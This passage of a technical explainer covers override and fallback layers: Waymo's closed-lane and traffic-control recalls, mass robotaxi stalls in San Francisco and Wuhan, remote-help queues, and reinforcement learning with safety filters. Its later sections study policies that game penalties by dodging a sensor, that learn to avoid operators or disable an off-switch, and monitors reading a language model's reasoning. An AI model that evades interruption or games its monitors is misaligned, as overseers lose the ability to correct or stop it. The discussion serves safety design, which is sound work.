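| Two sensors, half-correlated errors (d′ = 3.46) | 1.73 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Two sensors, independent errors (d′ = 4.24) | 2.12 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

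If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the second sensor adds nothing. Real scores rarely follow such simple curves, but moving any one detector's threshold trades false alarms against missed hazards whatever the curves' shape.

Waiting can also increase d, but in Tempe the car lost about 19 metres of braking distance while it waited. The system had already collected more than four seconds of evidence, which it repeatedly discarded. Keeping Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed would have improved the detector without any delay.

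### Situations without a rule: Waymo's closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's 2026 recalls involve scenes where the ordinary rules of the road no longer apply. For example, a closed lane can be clear of obstacles, so a check that looks for obstacles would not stop a car from driving into it.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo stopped freeway trips and recalled 3,871 cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes the May entries to software that prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of the construction zone, failed to recognize the zone, or both.

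These faults need different fixes. A car that did not recognize the zone needs better perception. If it recognized the zone but ranked another hazard higher, the error is in the order of its rules, and better cameras won't help. The new software addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

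The problem returned in the autumn. Citing the new filings, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. But three more cars drove into a coned-off construction area a few days later, on 9 November according to Rivers.

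California's Department of Motor Vehicles cites three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These are probably among the first eight, which would make 11 entries in all, but the state and the company may have dated the same event differently.

The DMV also cites a car that tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280 on 6 November. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so crews can clear debris or an accident. There are no cones, and the road ahead is empty. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

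On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The order restricts both the company's deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). In a statement, the department called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

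Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban will remain until Waymo proves that its corrections let the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state has set no timetable. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, and points out that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything in the closed lanes. That is only partly reassuring, because road crews work on foot in closed lanes and assume that no traffic will come through.

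On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Press reports disagree about how many vehicles were recalled. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently for each recall, with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars, had the same number. The 3,871 figure was therefore probably carried over by mistake, and 4,488 is the better figure for November.

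The intersection recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car seems to have treated the loss of the signal as permission to go. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It is still developing a permanent remedy for closed lanes, and is keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

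Waymo described a similar mistake in an earlier recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In both cases the trigger fired correctly but released the car too early. A safer rule would keep the car stopped until it detects a positive signal to go, such as a wave from the officer or the bus folding in its stop arm. Since an officer may simply walk away, the rule also needs a time limit after which the car asks a remote worker for help. These requests can also cause problems if many cars make them at once, as they did during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

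### Telling the causes apart in logs

An engineer can often find the cause of a failure by replaying the recorded data and changing one thing at a time. The engineer first swaps in the reading from a second sensor. If that changes the result, the original input was faulty. In the second replay, the engineer corrects the labels and positions of the objects in the scene to test whether the perception software was at fault. In the third, the engineer removes any delay, filter or braking limit. If the trigger still decides wrongly with correct inputs and none of these restraints, its rules either omit the situation or rank it wrongly.

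| Cause | Typical signs in the log | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | Two sensors disagree by a steady amount, or one jumps to an impossible value; the trigger fires again and again | Compare independent sensors, limit the total effect of repeated activations, and require a repair before handback |
| Wrong perception | Raw sensor data look normal, but an object's label, position or speed flickers or has no counterpart in the video | Improve the detector, keep an object's history when its label changes, and add a different kind of sensor |
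| Weakened trigger | The danger score crosses the threshold well before the fallback acts, or a setting blocks the response | Remove the delay or limit, and reduce false alarms through better evidence |
| Situation not covered | The car detects the cones, officer or police car correctly, but no check reacts, or another rule takes precedence | Write the missing rule or change the ranking, and keep the car out of such situations until then |

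One crash can have several causes. In Tempe, without the suppression, the car would have braked 1.2 seconds before impact, and with stable tracking it might have braked even earlier. An investigator who stopped after finding the suppression would have left the tracking fault in place.

A fallback layer can fail even when its trigger works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that detected possible deep water on faster roads and slowed down, but did not stop. In such cases, the detection is correct and the response is timely but too weak. The remedy is a stronger response, since lowering the trigger's threshold would only make the car slow down for more puddles.

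Missed activations are the hardest to find, because a log that starts recording when the fallback fires contains none of them. The operator needs an outside source of data. For closed lanes, it could compare every car's recorded route with the closures that highway agencies publish, and review each overlap whether or not the car noticed any cones. This would miss traffic breaks, which nobody publishes in advance, so the operator would also need reports from police and passengers.

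The same records help to show whether a fix has worked. Eight entries in the 37 days to 6 November is a rate of about 0.22 a day. If an update changed nothing and the entries were independent, the chance of none in the next n days would be

e^(−0.22n),

which falls below 5% only after about two weeks of normal freeway driving. Entries tend to come in groups, since several cars may meet the same cones on the same night, so it is better to count closures than cars. If the eight entries happened at only four closures, the company would need about four quiet weeks. NHTSA's new inquiry into the school-bus recall shows why the wait is worthwhile: Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

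## When many systems fall back at once

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so an event that stops one of them can stop hundreds at once. One stopped car on a city street usually delays the traffic behind it for a minute or two, but hundreds can close intersections and block one another, and they all need help from the same remote staff.

The average time each car spends stopped doesn't show this risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 800 cars spends 0.5% of its time stopped and waiting for help. If the stops are independent, an average of 4 cars are waiting at any moment, and more than 10 are waiting only about 0.3% of the time. If a shared cause makes all the cars stop together, the average is still 4, but no cars are waiting 99.5% of the time and all 800 are waiting the other 0.5%.

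*Correlated activations* are fallbacks that fire together because of a shared cause. They also affect the threshold rule, because the harm from a false activation grows with the number of cars that have already stopped. A designer who measures that harm one car at a time will underestimate it, and the trigger will fire too easily in a citywide emergency.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

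Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker before going. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections until an answer came. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

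The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and somebody had to retrieve it after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but even if all 1,593 had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

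Waymo does not report how many of the 7,000 crossings a remote worker approved, so the figure is not good evidence of how safely the cars would have crossed without that approval. Some accounts of the blackout, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That number appears to be a count of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

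SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo could not handle so many requests at once and should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo's timeline largely supports him. The cars did what their designers intended, and the company took almost an hour to suspend service after requests surged. But the design also included the confirmation rule, which relied on prompt answers. Waymo has since changed its software so that staff can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there have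 more context and send fewer requests.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others. He points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Answering a request from a car in the middle of a line achieves nothing until the car at the front has moved. Smith suspects that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

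### How a queue for help grows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that agents take seconds to answer on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

A city can't predict from those averages how the system will cope with a surge. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help.

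An invented example shows how quickly a comfortable system can fall behind. Suppose remote staff can clear 20 requests a minute and normally receive 4, so they are busy only a fifth of the time. A power cut then raises requests to 40 a minute. After t minutes, the number of waiting cars is

Q = (40 − 20)t.

After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 200/20 = 10 minutes. Even if requests then return to 4 a minute, staff need 12.5 minutes to clear the queue.

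This calculation assumes that waiting cars send no new requests and that the rest of the fleet keeps sending 40 a minute. But requests fall as more cars get stuck, because a stuck car reaches no more dark signals. If the 40 requests a minute come from 800 moving cars, the queue levels off at 400 cars, each waiting 20 minutes. Cars that repeat their requests, or block others that then ask for help, make the queue longer.

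The table returns to the simpler calculation and compares three changes.

| Change | Requests per minute | Staff capacity per minute | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the newest car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 50% more staff | 40 | 30 | 100 | 3.3 minutes |
| Cars handle half of their questions themselves | 20 | 20 | 0 | None |
| Cars stop waiting after two minutes | 40 | 20 | 80 | At most 2 minutes |

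Halving the requests works better than adding 50% more staff, which is a good argument for Waymo's software change. The two-minute limit keeps the queue short, but about 20 cars a minute then have to act without an answer.

Companies still need enough staff for the requests that remain. A shared pool of agents is efficient when requests are independent, because a busy minute in Phoenix can coincide with a quiet one in Los Angeles. In a blackout, though, the peak number of requests grows with the number of cars in the affected city. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but gave no numbers.

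Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. That makes sense, because a company can run 50 cars safely for years without learning whether it can handle 800 problems at once.

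### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months after the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm. The police confirmed that several cars had stopped in the middle of the road and that nobody was hurt. They suspected a system failure.

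Other details come from less official sources. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a news video, and cites local media reports that some passengers stayed in the cars for nearly two hours.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour he heard a recorded message citing a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a journey that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

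Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the most likely cause was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems. A July article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without citing a source, that the connection was lost and that this triggered a "minimal risk" response, which stopped the cars where they were.

City officials promised in April to publish the results of their investigation. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed a cause.

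In San Francisco, many answers from remote staff came late. The cars in Wuhan may have lost their connection and been unable to receive answers at all, in which case extra remote staff would not have helped.

More is known about the regulatory response than about the cause, although the first reports of the response were unofficial. In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand to more cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and three ministries did not immediately respond to its questions.

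San Vicente (2026) reported in July that China was allowing robotaxis again (*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's suburbs in August.

China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网, the version completed in June requires a car to handle the situation with its onboard system when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

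### A rule for when no help comes

The fallback layer needs a local rule of this kind because every other remedy needs a working connection or an available person. Waymo's filing describes cars that wait until an agent answers their request, and a designer could add a deadline to that wait. After a minute without an answer at a dark signal, the car could take its turn if it can clearly see every approach. Otherwise, it could pull over before the intersection.

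Markey's report found that several companies already design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they can't contact a remote worker in time. The report notes that this assumes the car can pull over without guidance, and the Wuhan passenger's account gives reason to doubt that every car can.

A local rule can also make many systems fall back at once. If 30 cars on the same street reach their deadline together, they may all look for the same few curb spaces. Giving the cars slightly different deadlines would spread out these maneuvers, and a car that sees a full curb could continue to the next street.

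### Limits and triggers for the whole fleet

A limit on simultaneous stops should never prevent a car from braking in an emergency. But a central system can count the stopped cars on each street, send others around them, and limit how many cars enter an area.

Such a limit would be useful even when nothing is wrong with the cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars went to the same crowded area near San Francisco's Presidio at the same time and got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and needed towing.

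A fleet-level trigger monitors the whole service for signs that many cars are in trouble. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. In the hypothetical queue, an alert after two minutes would go off with 40 cars waiting instead of 200.

Suspending service does not clear the streets immediately, because cars may have to cross the same dark intersections to get back to their depots. Waymo's facilities also lost power on 20 December, so it had started recalling cars at about 3 pm. During the suspension, it told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

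The company has since begun to act on forecasts. On 18 November 2026, it reduced its fleet before a storm, but one car still blocked a flooded San Francisco intersection and another became disabled elsewhere in the city. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo paused service at around 11 am that day. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo paused all service in the city from 4 am on 23 November, before the next storms. Pausing all service in advance keeps cars from blocking roads, but people lose rides unnecessarily if the forecast is wrong.

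### Access for emergency crews

During the December blackout, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers to hotline calls. A few workers reserved for the hotline could probably have handled 31 calls, even with hundreds of cars waiting for help.

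California has since tightened its rules. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

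Local emergency officials can also order companies to direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains. CDLLife, a trucking news site, reports that the DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates when public safety requires it.

An order to leave won't move a car that has lost its connection or is still waiting for permission to cross an intersection. The rules therefore also require companies to give first responders access to a manual override. San Francisco's fire department told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when crews get through to them, so firefighters have to move it themselves. Crews need to be able to do this quickly, without calling the company. Even one car can cause serious harm. The day before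 the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

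## Training a policy that an override can interrupt

A fallback layer changes what happens after a policy acts, and a policy that learns from experience will also learn from those changes. Engineers therefore have to choose whether to train the policy alone and add the fallback later, train it with the fallback active, or do the latter and also penalize each activation.

Most of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually learns to favor the actions that lead to the highest total reward, or *return*. The experiments mostly use small simulated machines such as pendulums, drones and spacecraft. Their exact numbers are a poor guide to cars, but the same mechanisms should affect any policy that learns this way.

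### Adding the fallback after training

Training the policy without the override requires no change to the training process, but the override can later put the policy in states that never came up in training. Suppose a drone has learned to cut across a corner that the fallback blocks. The fallback stops it at the edge, where it hovers almost motionless. The drone never hovered there in training, so it hasn't learned a good way to continue and may try to cut the corner again.

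In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how much a policy's performance drops when a filter that corrects unsafe commands is added only after training. They trained simulated drones to fly a figure eight in a permitted area 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break a limit. Out of a maximum return of 250, a policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 on its own and 200.2 with the filter added.

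Part of that drop comes from staying inside the limits, which the policy had not been following. But a policy trained with the filter scored 214.1 under the same limits, so about 14 of the 22 lost points were avoidable. Scores varied by about 14 to 17 points between runs, so this split is uncertain. The gap was clearer on a real drone, which flew five times with each policy. The policy trained without the filter averaged 263.5 out of 375, and the best one trained with it averaged 316.1.

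The policy can also lead the fallback into states that the fallback was not trained on. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a simulated one-legged robot with a fast policy and a separately trained, more careful fallback. A learned estimate of the fallback's chance of success triggered the switch between them. This estimate exceeded 99% at the robot's starting position, but the combined system succeeded less often than that. The researchers believe that the fast policy reached states that were missing from the data used to train the estimate.

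A fallback added after training can still work well. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tested shields on groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. In its experiments, the quality of the shield mattered more than when it was introduced. A permissive shield gave among the best results, with no collisions, both when it was active during training and when it was added to a finished policy. An overly strict shield left even trained policies only slightly better than random ones.

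### Training with the fallback active

A policy that trains with the fallback learns which actions get through and can plan around the rest. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that this need not cost any performance in the end. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes action a in state s. A *perfect* filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. Let Q(s, a) be the best return that the system can safely achieve after carrying out a. Then

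max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a).

The left side is the best the policy can achieve when it can propose any action, and the right side is the best that any safe policy could achieve. They are equal because every proposal results in a safe action, and the policy can get any safe action by proposing it.

The theorem assumes that training starts from safe states, that the filter never changes, and that the same filter stays on after release. In tests with a simulated car on two tasks, a filter that simulated its backup plan in advance allowed no violations. A learned approximation allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two standard methods, which had no filter. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the standard methods.

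Real filters are rarely perfect, and engineers often change them. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), updates to a shield reduced the policy's reward in several test environments, and the reward recovered only as the policy adapted. An engineer who moves a trigger's threshold on a finished system should expect a similar drop, and no recovery if the policy is no longer learning. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots for competitive games, calls it "critical" to use the same filter in training and deployment, because each policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides by that particular filter.

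Oh and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee how the policy behaves without the filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined whether policies come to depend on an override in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. "Run time assurance" is an aerospace term for this kind of fallback layer. They trained ten policies for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, override and training method, then tested all 880 with and without the override.

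One task was to dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that fell as it approached. With one type of override, policies trained without a penalty docked in 92% of tests when the override was on and 34% when it was off. On the easier pendulum task, policies trained the same way did just as well without the override. The random starting point of training also affected whether a policy came to depend on the override.

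This dependence does not always show up in success rates. For another type of override, the policies docked in 85% of tests with the override on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps in an average run. An engineer checking for dependence therefore needs to count violations as well as completed tasks.

A policy's dependence on the override can cause harm only when the override misses a hazard or shuts down, as the F-16's system does when its data may be unreliable. If the policy relies on the override to limit its speed, for example, nothing else prevents a crash when the override fails.

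More recent work supports keeping the override in training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, where longer waits save communication. Removing the override and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a drone. Both systems also became less steady. Because the test removed the override and the penalty together, it can't be used to separate their effects.

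### What the training record should store

At each step, a learning algorithm records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the policy proposes one action and the fallback carries out another, the engineer has to choose which action to record.

For example, a warehouse robot might have three states: Start, Ramp and Dock. From Start, it can take a long route to Dock for 3 points or go to Ramp for 0 points. On the ramp, it can drive slowly to Dock for 4 points or drive fast. Driving fast earns 10 points half the time, but otherwise the robot tips over and loses 100, for an average of −45. The fallback replaces every fast drive with a slow one.

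The table shows what the robot learns if it proposes "fast" on the ramp and the fallback drives slowly instead.

| What the record stores | Learned value of "fast" | Learned value of "slow" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action: "fast", 4 points | 4 | 4 | The robot has no reason to stop proposing "fast" |
| Executed action: "slow", 4 points | Whatever the robot guessed at first | 4 | It keeps proposing "fast" if its first guess was above 4 |
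| Proposed action with a penalty of 3: "fast", 1 point | 1 | 4 | It learns to propose "slow" |
| Proposed action with its simulated result: "fast", −45 points on average | −45 | 4 | It learns to propose "slow", and why |

Storing the executed action removes every example of the mistake, even though it seems more accurate. If the robot has learned on flat floors that driving fast is worth 10 points, it will get no data from the ramp to correct that estimate. Storing the proposed action at least lets the robot learn that "fast" gains nothing over "slow" there. That is enough for good performance with the fallback on, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem, but a robot indifferent between the two will sometimes drive fast and tip over once the fallback is off.

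In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared four kinds of training record: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, and a combination of the last two. They trained a simulated drone to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. The proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Storing the executed action helped when the override made the smallest safe correction, but hurt when the override replaced the action entirely.

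Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the override's replacement action is often one the policy would hardly ever have chosen. This is a particular problem for *on-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, which assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions chosen in some other way. In one of the team's docking experiments, PPO policies trained on executed actions never docked, with or without the override. When the override was on, it intervened on practically every step.

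### Penalizing each activation

A penalty gives the policy a reason to avoid the override, but it also punishes harmless behavior that happens to set off the trigger. Suppose the trigger on the ramp also fires on a share q of slow drives, and each activation costs c points. Driving slowly then appears to be worth 4 − qc. The robot will avoid the ramp and take the long route when

4 − qc < 3, or equivalently qc > 1.

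If the trigger fires falsely on half of the slow drives, any penalty above 2 makes the robot avoid the ramp, even though the ramp is worth one point more than the alternative. If it fires falsely on only 5% of them, the penalty can be as high as 20. Engineers should therefore reduce false activations before they increase the penalty, and they should use a mild penalty when the trigger has a wide safety margin.

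Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty directly. The reward at each step was

r = exp(−2‖p − p_ref‖²) − α‖u − u_safe‖²,

where p is the drone's position, p_ref is the position it should have, u is the proposed command, u_safe is the corrected one and α sets the weight of the penalty. The returns in the table leave the penalty out.

| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness of commands | Training steps that broke a limit |
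|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Alone, with a penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| With filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| With filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| With filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| With filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With a weak penalty, the policy was almost useless without the filter. At α = 10, it performed equally well with or without the filter and flew much more smoothly, with a small and uncertain loss of return. At α = 100, the return fell further, which is consistent with an overly cautious policy. But even the policies trained with the strongest penalties broke some limits when the team removed the filter, so a penalty can't replace the override.

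Hamilton and colleagues found that a penalty usually, but not reliably, reduced dependence on the override. In three-dimensional docking, penalized policies succeeded in 89% of tests with the override and 92% without it. In the two-dimensional version with the same type of override, they succeeded in 73% of tests with it and 46% without it. The team did not test how the size of the penalty affected dependence.

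Overall, they gave their highest rating to a different method, which trains without an override and penalizes actual violations. But they judged policies by how well they performed without the override, which is the wrong measure for a system that will always have one. In the drone experiment, a similar method came within 4 points of the best result with the filter on. This approach is reasonable in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but on real hardware, a policy that breaks limits on 67% of its training steps could destroy many drones.

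The policy can also learn to avoid the trigger instead of the hazard. For example, a robot that loses points whenever its front sensor detects a shelf less than half a metre away could learn to keep its distance, or to approach shelves sideways, where it has no sensor. Both remove the penalty, but the second makes the robot more dangerous because the fallback can no longer detect the shelf. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties can fail through this kind of "reward hacking", in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted.

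### Retraining after a takeover

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) train the learned policy whenever the fallback takes control. The policy keeps proposing actions, and the system simulates each one for a single step instead of executing it. It records the predicted result and attaches a large penalty if the action would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. The policy trains on these records until it regains control.

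The team tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456 and the policy received about 71,000 updates. The team then tested the policy alone from 1,000 starting positions. Runs that would have triggered the fallback had fallen from 100 to 8, and the rover reached the target 970 times, up from 865. Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on the situations where the policy had failed.

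The number of runs in which the rover ran out of time rose from 35 to 50 part-way through retraining, then fell to 22. During the rise, the policy may have avoided obstacles partly by making little progress. An engineer who stopped retraining early because activations had fallen would have released a slower rover. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test gives little evidence about how the rover would perform in new surroundings.

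In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues compared two kinds of training record. Policies trained on the fallback's actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, typically after about 15 steps, while policies trained on their own penalized proposals never did so in 500 steps. The second method also ended each training run after an unsafe proposal, so the type of record may not explain all of the difference.

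The Simplex safety proof still holds after retraining the policy, but each update changes how often the fallback takes over and how the system drives the rest of the time. Earlier measurements of both are then out of date.

### Interruptions that a policy should ignore

Engineers generally want a policy to adapt to an automatic filter but may not want it to adapt to a person with a stop button. A robot that loses reward whenever an operator stops it may learn to avoid the operator or disable the button.

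Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call a learning system *safely interruptible* if, after enough training, it learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. They show that this depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. *Q-learning* updates its estimate toward

r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. *Sarsa* updates toward

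r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the system actually takes next, even if an operator forced it.

If an operator stops the warehouse robot on the ramp half the time, and each stop earns 0 points, Q-learning with γ = 1 still assigns the ramp 4 points, the value of the best action there. The robot keeps using the ramp. Sarsa averages the 4 points for driving slowly with the 0 points for a stop, and assigns the ramp 2. The robot then learns to avoid the operator by taking the long route, which is worth 3. Orseau and Armstrong remove this effect by having Sarsa update toward the action that the policy would have chosen without the interruption.

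The proof for Q-learning in "Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The system also has to keep trying every action in every state forever. Operators may interrupt more and more often, but never so often that this exploration stops. The result holds only in the limit of infinite training, so a robot could still avoid its operator for much of its training. The proof also doesn't cover large neural networks trained with algorithms such as PPO.

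The proof also depends on storing the executed action. If the operator stops the robot while it is driving slowly, the record has to contain "stop, 0 points". If it contained "slow, 0 points", even Q-learning would estimate the value of slow driving on the ramp at only 2. Storing the executed action lets a policy learn as if the stop button did not exist, but it can also leave a policy proposing unsafe actions to a filter.

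Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general model of overrides by adding a function for the probability of each executed action, given the policy and the state. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that, under this model, Q-learning ignores the modification, whereas an agent trained with a version of Sarsa that learns from modified actions accounts for later interruptions and tries to disable the off-switch.

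Indifference to a known override is generally suboptimal, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out. The robot that keeps using the ramp averages 2 points when it could average 3. This loss is needless if the override is an automatic filter that will always be there, but it may be worth accepting for a stop button. If a system has both, its designer could store the proposed action with a mild penalty when the filter intervenes, and the executed action when a person does.

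### Triggers that read a model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a trigger can search this text for signs of trouble. But the policy itself produces the text, unlike a distance sensor's readings, so training can change the text without changing the behavior.

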